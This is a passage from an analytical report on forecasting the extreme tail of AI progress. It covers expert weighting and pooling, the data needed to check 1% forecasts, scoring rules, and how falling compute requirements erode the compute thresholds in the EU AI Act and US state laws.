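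Moderate changes in weight have little effect on a far tail. In the opening example, the 99th percentile is 5.6 doublings if the faster expert has 20% of the weight and 6.2 with 80%, but it drops to 2.3 if that expert has no weight. The cutoff can therefore matter more than the rest of the scoring, and analysts often choose the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the best score. The cutoff can also make the weights unstable. Cooke and colleagues describe a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seeds. They recalculated the weights from every possible set of 13 seeds. Eight experts received some weight in at least one set, and the weights of seven of them ranged from 0% to 100%.

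### Does performance weighting work?

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticizes early tests of the method for evaluating it with its own scoring formula and on the same seed questions that had determined the weights.

Later tests address the second objection. Cooke and colleagues calculated weights from about 80% of each study's seeds and scored the combined forecast on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of 49 studies. However, the score was still the product of calibration and information, and the advantage came from information. The average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, while a perfectly calibrated forecast has an expected score of 0.5.

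This is good evidence that the method gives narrower ranges with slightly worse calibration. That trade-off is less attractive to someone who mainly fears underestimating the fast tail than to most users. The test also provides little evidence about extremes, because a study with ten seeds leaves two for each test, and on average only 0.2 of their true values would fall outside a calibrated 90% range.

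### Seed questions about AI

According to Hanea and Nane, a main assumption of the method is that performance on the seed questions predicts performance on the real ones. This assumption is doubtful for jumps. One expert might give no chance of a jump in the next year, and another might give 3%. In the earlier model, their 95th percentiles are 2.7 and 2.9 doublings, but their 99th percentiles are 3.0 and 6.9. Seed questions that cover only the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles can hardly distinguish these experts, even if a jump occurs. The expert who rules jumps out also gets a slightly better information score.

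Seed questions about past AI benchmarks also test memory instead of judgment when experts remember the scores. Questions about upcoming results avoid this, but the results may take too long to arrive. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) included calibration questions in a survey of AI experts, but many had not resolved by the time of the analysis. The researchers instead used a cruder check, separating out the 41 of 157 experts who had claimed absolute certainty on at least one of these questions.

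AI benchmarks also tend to rise together, but the calibration score assumes that seed variables are independent. Suppose an expert forecasts ten perfectly correlated benchmarks, and fast progress pushes all ten results above the expert's 95th percentiles. This would happen to a calibrated expert in one year out of twenty. Yet the standard formula gives the expert a calibration score below one in a trillion, and therefore almost no weight. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this dependence. A correction would make the penalty fairer, but ten related benchmarks would still provide less evidence about the expert's calibration than ten independent ones.

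An analyst could also weight experts by their general forecasting records. In the LEAP survey, Murphy and colleagues compared public participants' accuracy in earlier studies with their forecasts about AI. The correlations ranged from −0.2 to 0.27, so weighting the public's answers by past accuracy would probably change the combined forecast little. Seed questions are still useful for finding experts whose ordinary ranges are far too narrow, but an analyst has to rely more on the experts' reasoning to weight their opinions about jumps.

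### What the choice means for LEAP

LEAP's published "pooled distributions" are linear pools of curves that the researchers fitted to each expert's quartiles. Across the questions where experts could express uncertainty, 49% of the variance came from individuals' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts, so an analyst who discards the disagreement loses about half the variance.

If individual uncertainty and disagreement between experts both follow bell curves, and each expert's standard deviation is one doubling, the 99th percentile is 3.3 doublings above the centre with disagreement included and 2.3 without it, about a twofold difference in time horizon. Disagreement's share of the variance depends on the question and the date. For the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist, disagreement accounts for 35% of the variance in forecasts for 2025 and 47% in those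 for 2030. For the share of new drug sales that will come from AI-discovered drugs, it accounts for 59% in forecasts for 2030 and 52% in those for 2040.

The choice of rule is visible even in the middle of LEAP's distributions, where the fitted curves matter less.

| Question | Median of experts' 25th and 75th percentiles | 25th and 75th percentiles of the linear pool |
|---|---|---|
| Work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 9% to 28% | 7.3% to 34.6% |
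| Sales of newly approved drugs that come from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 10% to 43% | 8.4% to 53.8% |

Further out in the tail, a few people can determine the result of a linear pool. With equal weights, four of LEAP's 339 experts make up 1.2% of the panel, so if those four were certain of an extreme value, they would set the 99th percentile on their own. Automatically dropping the most extreme forecasts would remove such answers whether the experts had understood something the others missed or had misread the question. LEAP asks panelists to explain their forecasts, so its researchers can read the explanations for these few answers before deciding whether to keep them.

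## Can a 1% forecast be checked or rewarded?

A planner who keeps a few extreme answers in the pool would want to know whether the people who gave them have a good record with 1% forecasts, but building such a record takes far more questions than AI forecasting provides.

### How many questions a test needs

Suppose an expert states a 99th percentile for each of n independent questions, and any result above it counts as a miss. If the expert's true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a rate of 1%, this chance falls to 5% at 299 questions, so it takes about 300 questions without a miss to say with 95% confidence that the expert's rate is no worse than 1%. This is a harsh standard, because an expert whose rate is exactly 1% should expect three misses in 300 questions and would meet it only one time in twenty.

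A more lenient test could allow up to three misses on 100 questions. An expert with a true miss rate of 1% would then have about a 2% chance of failing, and an expert whose "1%" is really 5% would have about a 74% chance. But an expert whose "1%" is really 2% would have only a 14% chance of failing, even though that error halves the planner's estimate of the expected damage.

The table shows that less extreme tails are easier to check. The last column assumes a test that wrongly fails 5% of calibrated experts and catches 80% of experts who miss twice as often as they state.

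| Stated chance of a miss | Questions without a miss for 95% confidence | Questions needed to catch a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | about 900 |
| 5% | 59 | about 170 |
| 10% | 29 | about 80 |

Even ordinary forecasting skill takes a while to establish. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by a participant in the tournament that first identified superforecasters, says it takes around 100 questions, or nine months in that tournament, to tell consistently accurate people from lucky ones. LEAP asks five or six questions a month, so asking 300 would take about four and a half years, and many of its questions don't resolve until 2030 or 2040. Having 339 experts answer each question doesn't help much, because they are all forecasting the same outcome.

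### Shared causes

These figures assume independent questions, but one advance can raise scores on many AI benchmarks at once. Suppose an expert ignores jumps and sets 99th percentiles that are right only for ordinary years. Suppose also that jumps happen in 3% of years, and that in those years 60% of results exceed the expert's 99th percentile. The expert's true miss rate is then 2.8%. With 100 independent questions, the four-miss rule would flag this expert about 30% of the time. If all 100 questions are about the same year, it would do so only about 5% of the time, because most years have no jump.

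Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions that share a cause and ρ is the correlation between their misses. In this example ρ is about 0.38, so 100 questions about one year are equivalent to fewer than three independent questions for estimating the miss rate.

Asking more questions about the same year barely helps. The organisers would have to run the test for 98 years to have a 95% chance of seeing even one jump. They could use many short questions spread over time to check whether an expert's ordinary ranges are too narrow, but not whether the expert is right about jumps.

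### Paying for the right percentile

An organiser can still pay experts in a way that makes honesty the best policy. The usual method for percentiles is the *quantile score*, also called pinball loss. If q is the stated value, y the result and τ the probability level (0.01 for a 1st percentile), the loss is:

τ × (y − q) if y ≥ q

(1 − τ) × (q − y) if y < q

Raising q by one unit adds 1 − τ to the expert's loss if the result is below q and subtracts τ if it is above. These effects cancel out on average when the chance of a result below q is τ, so the expert minimises the expected loss by stating their true percentile. Murphy and colleagues use this score for LEAP's quartiles.

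The incentive to report accurately is very weak at the 1st percentile. Suppose an expert's belief about when a capability will arrive follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of two years. The expert's true 1st percentile is 4.7 years before the median, but the expert carelessly states the 5th percentile, which is 3.3 years before it. This 1.4-year error raises the expected loss by only 8 days, from 19 to 27. The same error in the median would raise it by 65 days.

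On about 95% of questions, the careless expert also scores five days better than an honest one with the same belief. The careless expert scores worse only when the capability arrives unusually early, but the difference can then reach about 490 days. After 20 independent questions, the careless expert is still ahead about 46% of the time. In a contest that pays only the winner, someone could therefore beat a whole field of honest rivals nearly half the time by giving careless answers. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that large prizes for top performers can encourage more extreme forecasts.

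Stated probabilities have a similar problem under the Brier score, which LEAP uses for such questions. This score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Reporting 0.1% when the expert believes 1% adds the same amount to the expected penalty as reporting 50.9% when the expert believes 50%. Under a logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, the first error adds about 87 times as much as the second. This makes the logarithmic score a better choice for small probabilities, although most of the penalty still depends on an event that rarely occurs.

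### What average scores cannot reveal

A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves that even a proper rule can give almost the same expected score to two forecasts with completely different tails.

Their proof mixes a tiny share of a heavy-tailed distribution into the true one. Even if that share is one thousandth, the heavy tail dominates the mixture far enough out, so the forecast has the wrong kind of tail. Yet the expected score worsens by at most about a thousandth of what a forecaster would lose by reporting the original distribution if outcomes followed the heavy-tailed one. Shrinking the share can make the difference in score arbitrarily small.

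The theorem covers properties such as the highest possible value and the shape parameter k from extreme value theory. It doesn't cover the 99th percentile, and the quantile score can correctly reward forecasts of that percentile. Brehmer and Strokorb point out that high percentiles are less extreme than the properties they studied and are often what people need in practice. The main obstacle for a 1% forecast is therefore the amount of data. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) repeats the warning that evaluating rare events can take large samples even with a suitable score.

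Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, show that combining several scoring rules doesn't escape the theorem. They propose checking calibration separately above a high threshold. One check is whether results exceed the threshold as often as forecast:

occurrence ratio = number of results above the threshold / sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding it

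One check divides how often results exceed a high threshold by how often the expert forecast they would. This ratio should approach 1 as the threshold rises, and a ratio of 2 means that extremes happen twice as often as forecast. The other check is whether the results above the threshold are as far above it as forecast. If the threshold is an expert's 95th percentile, one in five of the results above it should also exceed the 99th. An expert can pass either check and fail the other.

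Allen and colleagues applied these checks to rainfall forecasts for central Europe. One model used a logistic distribution and another used an extreme value distribution. The logistic model's average score was about 1% better, but its tail was much too light. The extreme value model did far better in the tail, although it didn't pass every statistical test at every threshold.

The rainfall tests used 81,548 pairs of forecasts and measurements from 112 weather stations over two years. About 400 measurements exceeded the highest threshold, which was near the 99.5th percentile. The simulated examples used a million observations each. The rainfall tests also treated the pairs as independent, though one storm can bring rain to several stations on the same day. With 100 independent AI questions, a calibrated expert would expect five results above the 95th percentile and one above the 99th. Tail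 calibration is a good way to check a forecast's tail once the data exist, but it doesn't reduce the amount of data needed.

### Forecasts that resolve late or never

Some questions about AI will not resolve for decades, and others have no objective answer. For such questions, *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes paying forecasters to predict one another. The organiser splits skilled forecasters into two independent groups and rewards each person for getting close to the other group's median. If people expect the other group to work hard and answer honestly, their best prediction of its median is their own best estimate of the truth.

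Forecasters could also coordinate on a lazy answer. In one of the paper's examples, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win if they all say zero, all repeat a figure from a quick search, or all do serious modelling and agree on the result. The lazy options stop working if everyone knows that at least one forecaster will do the serious modelling and expects such modelling to lead to the same answer. Organisers also have to prevent friends in different groups from sharing answers.

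Karger and colleagues tested the method on ten questions that resolved within a month, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices. The analysis covered 1,284 people recruited online, who gave percentiles from the 5th to the 95th. One group competed to match the real outcomes, another competed to match the forecasts of a superforecaster panel, and a third had no incentive to be accurate. The first two groups' medians were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third group's.

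When the researchers scored all five percentiles, people predicting the panel did slightly worse than those predicting outcomes (p = 0.03). But this comparison is weak evidence about tails, because the score was the sum of the squared distances from each percentile to the result. Someone would get the best expected score by giving their mean for all five percentiles, so the measure favours ranges that are too narrow.

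Reciprocal scoring also has a weakness in forecasting jumps. Suppose, as in the earlier pooling example, that two forecasters in ten give a jump a 10% chance and the rest rule it out. Forecasters are rewarded for matching the median, which is zero here, so the two can maximise their reward by reporting zero. Persuading the others would solve this, but a forecaster who expects to fail has a reason to hide a belief that a planner needs to hear. The method also can't correct an error that everyone shares. If all the forecasters overstate small probabilities, the predictions that score best will be too high as well.

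### A vote share mistaken for a probability

LEAP uses a related design for questions that no data can settle, such as which of its three scenarios for AI progress by 2030 will come true. It asks how panelists will vote on the scenarios, so the organisers can count the votes even if people never agree on the answer.

The first version of the LEAP report nevertheless described the average answer for rapid progress as a "23% chance". In the comments on the institute's post *Introducing LEAP*, Bouchard objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability, just as a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote isn't a 55% chance of winning. The institute corrected the report and the post to describe a share of votes.

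An expert's probability of rapid progress can be very different from the share of panelists the expert expects to choose "rapid". Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and thinks 90% of panelists would choose "rapid" if it happened and 15% would if it didn't. The expected share is 0.10 × 90% + 0.90 × 15%, or about 23%. Another expert might give rapid progress a 25% chance, but expect 80% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happened and only 4% if it didn't. That expert's expected share is also 23%.

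Small probabilities are even harder to recover. Under the first expert's assumptions about the panel, a 1% chance of rapid progress gives an expected share of 15.8%, and no chance gives 15%. An expert's guess about how colleagues will vote would easily hide that difference. Some respondents may also have given a probability instead of an expected share, so the published average could mix the two.

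A better question would ask for the probability that at least half of panelists choose "rapid". The organisers could still resolve it by counting votes, and the answer would be the probability of a definite event, though it would also reflect some uncertainty about the panel's judgment. In a later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to give timelines for a "rapid AI progress" scenario, which is closer to what a planner wants to know.

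### Substitutes for a direct test

The most practical substitute is to test experts' 5% and 10% tails. About 80 independent questions are enough to catch most experts whose 10% tail actually contains the outcome 20% of the time, and organisers could collect them within a few years by asking about many subjects over short periods. If an expert fails at 10%, planners have good reason to distrust their 1% forecast. Passing is weaker evidence that the 1% forecast is reliable, because errors tend to grow further into the tail and ordinary questions rarely involve jumps.

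Organisers can check forecasts for consistency without waiting for results. LEAP already removes answers in which a higher percentile has a lower value. More demanding checks compare answers to different questions. Suppose an expert gives a jump a 1% chance next year and a 40% chance within ten years. A constant 1% chance each year adds up to only 9.6% over a decade, and reaching 40% would take about 5% a year. The expert may have a good reason to expect the risk to rise, but should be able to explain it. This check can expose a bad forecast, but consistent answers can still be wrong.

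Another option is for experts who disagree about a small probability to bet on a related question where their forecasts differ more. *Is there a nice way to bet on large-evidence, small-probability differences?*, a forum discussion, raises this as a way to reward people for judging small probabilities well. Suppose one expert gives a 0.1% chance of a jump next year and another gives 3%, mainly because they disagree about whether AI will soon design better experiments than human researchers. If the first expert gives that a 10% chance of happening within six months and the second gives it 60%, a bet on it would be informative whichever way it turned out. However, it would test only that part of their reasoning, and they might still disagree about how likely better experiments are to cause a jump.

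The remaining option is to judge the reasoning behind a forecast. LEAP awards prizes for the best written explanations, using human and AI judges and keeping the criteria secret so that panelists can't game them. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that reciprocal scoring be used to judge how insightful explanations are. Either approach could favour persuasive writing over accuracy.

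A narrower audit may be more useful, in which a reviewer asks what the current record is, how the question resolves, what past cases the expert considered, and what would have to happen for the result to exceed the 99th percentile. In the 2022 tournament, a reviewer who asked superforecasters for the current MATH record could have found within minutes that their first forecasts had not allowed for Minerva.

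## How do tail estimates bear on compute thresholds?

Several laws already contain *compute thresholds*, whose usefulness depends on a 1% forecast of AI progress that nobody can check soon. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a model's developer has extra duties, such as notifying a regulator or assessing the model's risks. It selects models for scrutiny before anyone knows what they can do. The faster developers learn to reach the same ability with less compute, the sooner the threshold stops selecting the right models.

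### The thresholds in law

The EU AI Act has the lowest threshold. In the July 2026 text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can also apply these duties to a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

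California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The total includes compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other later changes to the model. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have further duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

New York's RAISE Act will use the same two numbers from January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026). An earlier Senate text also required a compute cost above $100 million and had a separate category for models made by *distillation*, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. The 2026 amendment dropped both. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law.

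The United States currently has no federal compute threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The July 2026 text of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act also used 10²⁶ (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026), but she has since revised the bill, so that number may have changed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the revised bill and two new rivals, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act. All three would have a new regulator set up evaluations of advanced AI and would let the government block dangerous models. The regulator would still need a rule for deciding which models to evaluate.

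### Where the numbers came from

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* says the 10²⁵ threshold is meant to capture models at least as capable as the most advanced ones so far, and estimates that such a training run costs tens of millions of euros. California's legislature wanted warning of serious risks from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies. Neither its findings nor those in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) explain why the threshold is 10²⁶ rather than 10²⁵ or 10²⁷. The 10²⁶ figure was already familiar by 2025, when *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* described it as an emerging standard for extra scrutiny.

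None of these official explanations uses an elicited tail estimate, or any forecast of how fast the compute needed for a dangerous ability will fall. The thresholds roughly match the compute used to train the largest models at the time, or the compute lawmakers expected such models to use soon. That is a sensible way to start regulating a few large companies, but it doesn't allow for unusually fast progress.

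Proposals for international agreements differ much more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight, four of which would ban training above a specified amount of compute, set at 10²⁴ FLOP in one, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in two. This thousandfold range partly reflects different aims, but it also reflects how little agreement there is on where danger begins.

### How a threshold erodes

Let r be the yearly fall, in powers of ten, in the training compute needed for a given ability. An ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will, after t years, take:

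10^(26 − rt)

Hadshar, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, set out older ranges for r. Epoch AI's range, based on past progress in language and vision models, was 0.21 to 0.65. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, the superforecasters' range was 0.09 to 0.2 and the experts' was 0.15 to 0.23.

A newer estimate is much higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho guesses that the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. In powers of ten, r is 1, with an 80% interval from 0.3 to 1.7.

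| Source of r | Range of r | Fall in compute over three years | Compute then needed, if 10²⁶ today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.09 to 0.2 | 1.9 to 4 times | 5.4 × 10²⁵ to 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | 0.15 to 0.23 | 2.8 to 4.9 times | 3.5 × 10²⁵ to 2.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Epoch AI, older range | 0.21 to 0.65 | 4.3 to 89 times | 2.3 × 10²⁵ to 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | 0.3 to 1.7 | 8 to 125,000 times | 1.3 × 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁰ |

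The superforecasters' estimates imply that training a model with the ability would still take more compute than the EU's threshold after three years. Ho's best guess implies that it would take 10²³ FLOP, about a third of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

The superforecasters' whole range lies below Ho's, but the tournament asked a different question, about how efficiently developers would be able to train an image classifier on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures. The compute needed for that task had fallen by a factor of 44 in seven years, or 0.23 powers of ten a year. Even the superforecasters' 95th percentile for efficiency grew more slowly than that between 2024 and 2030. Some participants pointed out that people rarely updated the public record of results and might lose interest in it. As with LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize Problems, a low forecast may reflect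 how the question resolves more than expectations about technology. The ranges also leave out most of the disagreement between participants, because they use the medians of participants' 5th and 95th percentiles.

Ho calls the evidence behind the newer numbers "pretty shoddy". Most studies compare models that reached similar scores at different dates with different amounts of compute, and there are few such models. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that is a 244-million-fold improvement per year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports direct comparisons that gave rates from 2-fold to 400-fold per year, with a median of about 10-fold, but describes the method as unreliable. Statistical models have weaknesses too. One of Ho's models assumed that all developers have equally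 good algorithms and data at any given time, and dropping that assumption could make the estimated rate up to nine times slower.

Other methods give different central estimates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) used the falling price of running benchmarks and got about 3× per year, while *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) used data on time horizons and got about 3.5×. The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which covers models that reach a level of ability with less compute than any model before them. At 3× per year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three years. At 60× per year, it would take 4.6 × 10²⁰, which is 8,000 times less. The central estimates therefore span a wider range than many forecasters' tails.

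### From an interval to a 5% or 1% tail

Ho's interval ends at the 90th percentile, so higher percentiles again depend on a fitted curve. A normal curve for r, fitted to Ho's best guess and interval, has a 95th percentile of 1.9 and a 99th of 2.3. After three years, the ability would take 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP at the 95th percentile and 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP at the 99th. With a Laplace curve fitted to the same points, it would take 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP at the 99th.

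A regulator shouldn't use these numbers as thresholds. By the Commission's estimate of training costs, 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP comes to between a few hundred and a couple of thousand euros. It is hard to believe there is a 5% chance that someone could reproduce one of today's largest models for that price in three years. An expert who saw this implication would probably shorten the tail.

The calculation may exaggerate the fall because it assumes that one unknown rate holds for all three years. If the rate varied independently from year to year, with the same spread, the 95th percentile would be a fall of 4.6 powers of ten instead of 5.7. However, Ho's interval mostly reflects uncertainty about the long-run rate, and that uncertainty doesn't average out across years.

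The other reason is that some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. As Ho reports the results, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Switching from the LSTM to the Transformer accounts for 72% of the measured efficiency gains at 2023 levels of compute, on a log scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of progress might amount to only a factor of 20, against an earlier estimate of 22,000 for language models in general. So r should shrink as the compute needed for an ability falls, and it is unsafe to assume a constant r over five or six powers of ten. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so applying their results to the largest models requires extrapolating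 far upward. Ho also thinks that much of the measured progress comes from better data, which may not depend on scale in the same way.

It is safer to ask how long a threshold stays ahead of an ability. If the first model with the ability took C FLOP and the threshold is L, a model below the threshold can match it after:

t = (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ L) / r

Suppose the first model took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Value of r | Time until a model below 10²⁶ matches it | Time until a model below 10²⁵ matches it |
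|---|---|---|
| 0.2, top of the superforecasters' range | 3.5 years | 8.5 years |
| 1, Ho's best guess | 8 months | 20 months |
| 1.9, 95th percentile of the normal curve | 4.4 months | 11 months |
| 2.3, 99th percentile of the normal curve | 3.7 months | 9 months |

The 5% and 1% forecasts are now close together, differing by less than a month for the higher threshold, whereas the compute needed after three years differed by a factor of 13. A regulator who asks experts for a time therefore relies much less on the shape of the far tail. The central estimate of r still matters a lot, and more research could improve it.

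### Sudden gains, distillation and compute after training

A sudden gain of g powers of ten changes the formula to 10^(26 − rt − g). "Reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may be a recent example. According to Ho's summary of earlier research, the first of these models brought a gain on some science and mathematics benchmarks equivalent to using about ten times as much training compute, so g was about 1. That is a year of progress at Ho's best guess for r, but five years or more at the superforecasters' estimates.

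Suppose there is a 3% chance each year of another tenfold gain, or about 9% over three years. Adding this chance to the normal curve raises the 95th percentile of the fall in compute from 5.7 to 5.8 powers of ten, and the 99th from 6.8 to 7.0. In the earlier example about time horizons, a 3% chance of a jump more than doubled the 99th percentile. The effect is much smaller here because forecasters are already so unsure of the ordinary rate. A thousandfold gain would raise the 99th percentile to 8.1. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes how such a gain could go unnoticed at first, using a hypothetical algorithm that doubles efficiency at 10¹⁵ FLOP but multiplies it by 1,000 at 10²⁵.

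Distillation can also greatly reduce the compute needed to train a smaller model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the language model it learned from, with about 3% of the training compute. At the same ratio, distilling a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would take 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under the state thresholds. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act count the compute used for later changes to a model, but their definitions don't mention the compute used to train a separate teacher model.

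Someone has to train the teacher before it can be distilled into a student, so regulators would already have had a chance to examine a model with similar abilities. Distillation therefore weakens a threshold's coverage of copies more than its coverage of new capabilities. Adding 1.5 orders of magnitude for distillation would also count part of its effect twice if, as is likely, some of the models used to estimate r were already distilled.

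The state thresholds count compute used for reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, but not for running the finished model (*inference*). *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed existing threshold regimes and found none that imposes a duty based on inference. If letting a model work longer on each problem were worth a tenfold increase in training compute, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could do what would otherwise take 10²⁶, and its legal status wouldn't change. The effect on risk depends on who can run that much inference. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests that dangerous amounts might be feasible only on large clusters that governments would already be watching.

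### Forecasting questions that fix the scale

Metaculus' *When will an 8 hour, 80% reliability time horizon be achieved* (2025) asks when a Google model of the same scale as Gemini 2.5 Pro will reach an eight-hour time horizon on METR's tasks at an 80% success rate. A companion question covers an Anthropic model of Claude Opus 4's scale. Most time-horizon forecasts combine the effects of better algorithms and larger training runs. These questions hold scale fixed and so isolate the effect of better algorithms, which is roughly what r measures.

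The forecast is not useful yet. In August 2025, the "community prediction" for the Google question had a median of July 2029, but it came from only one forecaster.

The question's wording would also cause trouble with a larger crowd. Neither company has published its model's training compute, so people could disagree about what counts as the same scale. The date also depends on whether Google builds a model of that size and whether METR tests it. If Google built only larger models, the question could stay open for years after the ability became possible.

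A regulator could instead ask forecasters for the probability that, by the end of 2029, any developer matches a named 2026 model using less than 10²⁴ FLOP, including the compute for any teacher model. Repeating the question with limits of 10²⁵, 10²³ and 10²² FLOP would show the shape of the tail without requiring anyone to state a percentile. Versions that resolve within a year could serve as seed questions, though organisers would need reliable estimates of training compute, which developers often keep secret.

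### Are thresholds still worth having?

The main argument for compute thresholds is that they can be applied early, because a developer knows how much compute it has set aside long before it knows what the model will be able to do. The EU requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass its compute threshold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* adds that low-risk training runs below the threshold avoid the regulatory burden. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that tests for dangerous capabilities can miss kinds of failure that nobody thought to test for, whereas compute is an objective quantity. Training a model is also easier to monitor than running it. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

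The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that fixed compute thresholds will probably fail to reduce risk because "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews this criticism and adds that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training. Someone could therefore make an existing model more dangerous with far too little additional compute to trigger a compute rule.

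Much of the disagreement depends on whether the danger comes from the first model with an ability or from the smaller models that follow. The first is usually among the largest models of its time, so a threshold somewhat below the largest training runs should cover it even if r is very high. There are exceptions. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists an analysis of why OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which was that it concentrated on further training of a smaller model. A threshold between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed GPT-5. Still, the argument supports using thresholds as a first filter, which is also how *Beyond Training* describes them.

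The critics have a stronger case about the models that follow. If a regulator needs two years to prepare for widespread access to an ability, a threshold of 10²⁶ gives too little time even at Ho's best guess for r, and only a few months at the fast tail.

### Repairs

The simplest fix is to revise the compute threshold regularly. EU law requires the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary to reflect better algorithms and hardware, and the Commission can do so without a new law. California's Department of Technology will recommend changes every year from 2027, but the legislature decides whether to adopt them. New York's AI office can recommend changes in yearly reports from 2028. If progress is at the 95th percentile of the normal curve, the compute needed for an ability falls tenfold in about six months, and a yearly cycle would be too slow.

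Regulators also have to decide whether to raise or lower the compute threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. If that continues, a developer whose largest run takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will use more than 10²⁸ FLOP in three years. A threshold meant to single out the most advanced models should therefore rise. But one meant to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability should fall, to 10²³ FLOP by Ho's best guess, so a single threshold cannot serve both purposes.

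The dispute over a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 concerned the first purpose. The bill would have classed models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Rising compute budgets make that plausible for any fixed threshold. On the second purpose, Barnett argues that governments would have to keep lowering a limit on dangerous training runs. They would then have to monitor ever smaller clusters, which would become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough for such a run. Barnett therefore expects that a halt of more than a few months would also need restrictions on research.

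Capability triggers avoid the need to choose an amount of compute. The EU already has one in the Commission's power to designate smaller models. But somebody has to test a model first, which loses the early warning that makes compute useful, and results can go out of date between tests, as they do in companies' own testing. The two approaches work reasonably well together if compute determines which models developers must test and the results determine what they must do next. Regulators would then also need to test some models below the threshold, perhaps starting with the most widely used.

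Developer-level rules depend less on r. New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would cover frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on development over three years, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). A company that learned to build the same model with a hundredth of the compute would remain covered as long as its spending stayed above that threshold. It would also have to report every quarter how much of its AI research is automated, which could give the state early evidence that r is about to rise. The bill would let a state office limit the compute that developers use for training and automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risks.

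But a spending rule misses anyone who can copy an ability cheaply. If 10²⁵ FLOP costs tens of millions of euros, 10²³ costs hundreds of thousands, which many small companies could afford. A company that spent that much would fall below both the compute threshold and the spending limit. Regulators could still cover it if they had a power like the European Commission's to designate models below the compute threshold, but only after someone had noticed what its model could do.

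## How do tail estimates set safety margins?

Laws with compute thresholds specify which models need scrutiny, but developers still have to decide how often to test and how early to have safeguards ready. These decisions create a *safety margin*, the distance in capability, compute or time between the last test and the level the developer considers dangerous. The right margin depends on how fast AI could progress and how much worse it is to act too late than too early.

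### Which percentile a decision needs

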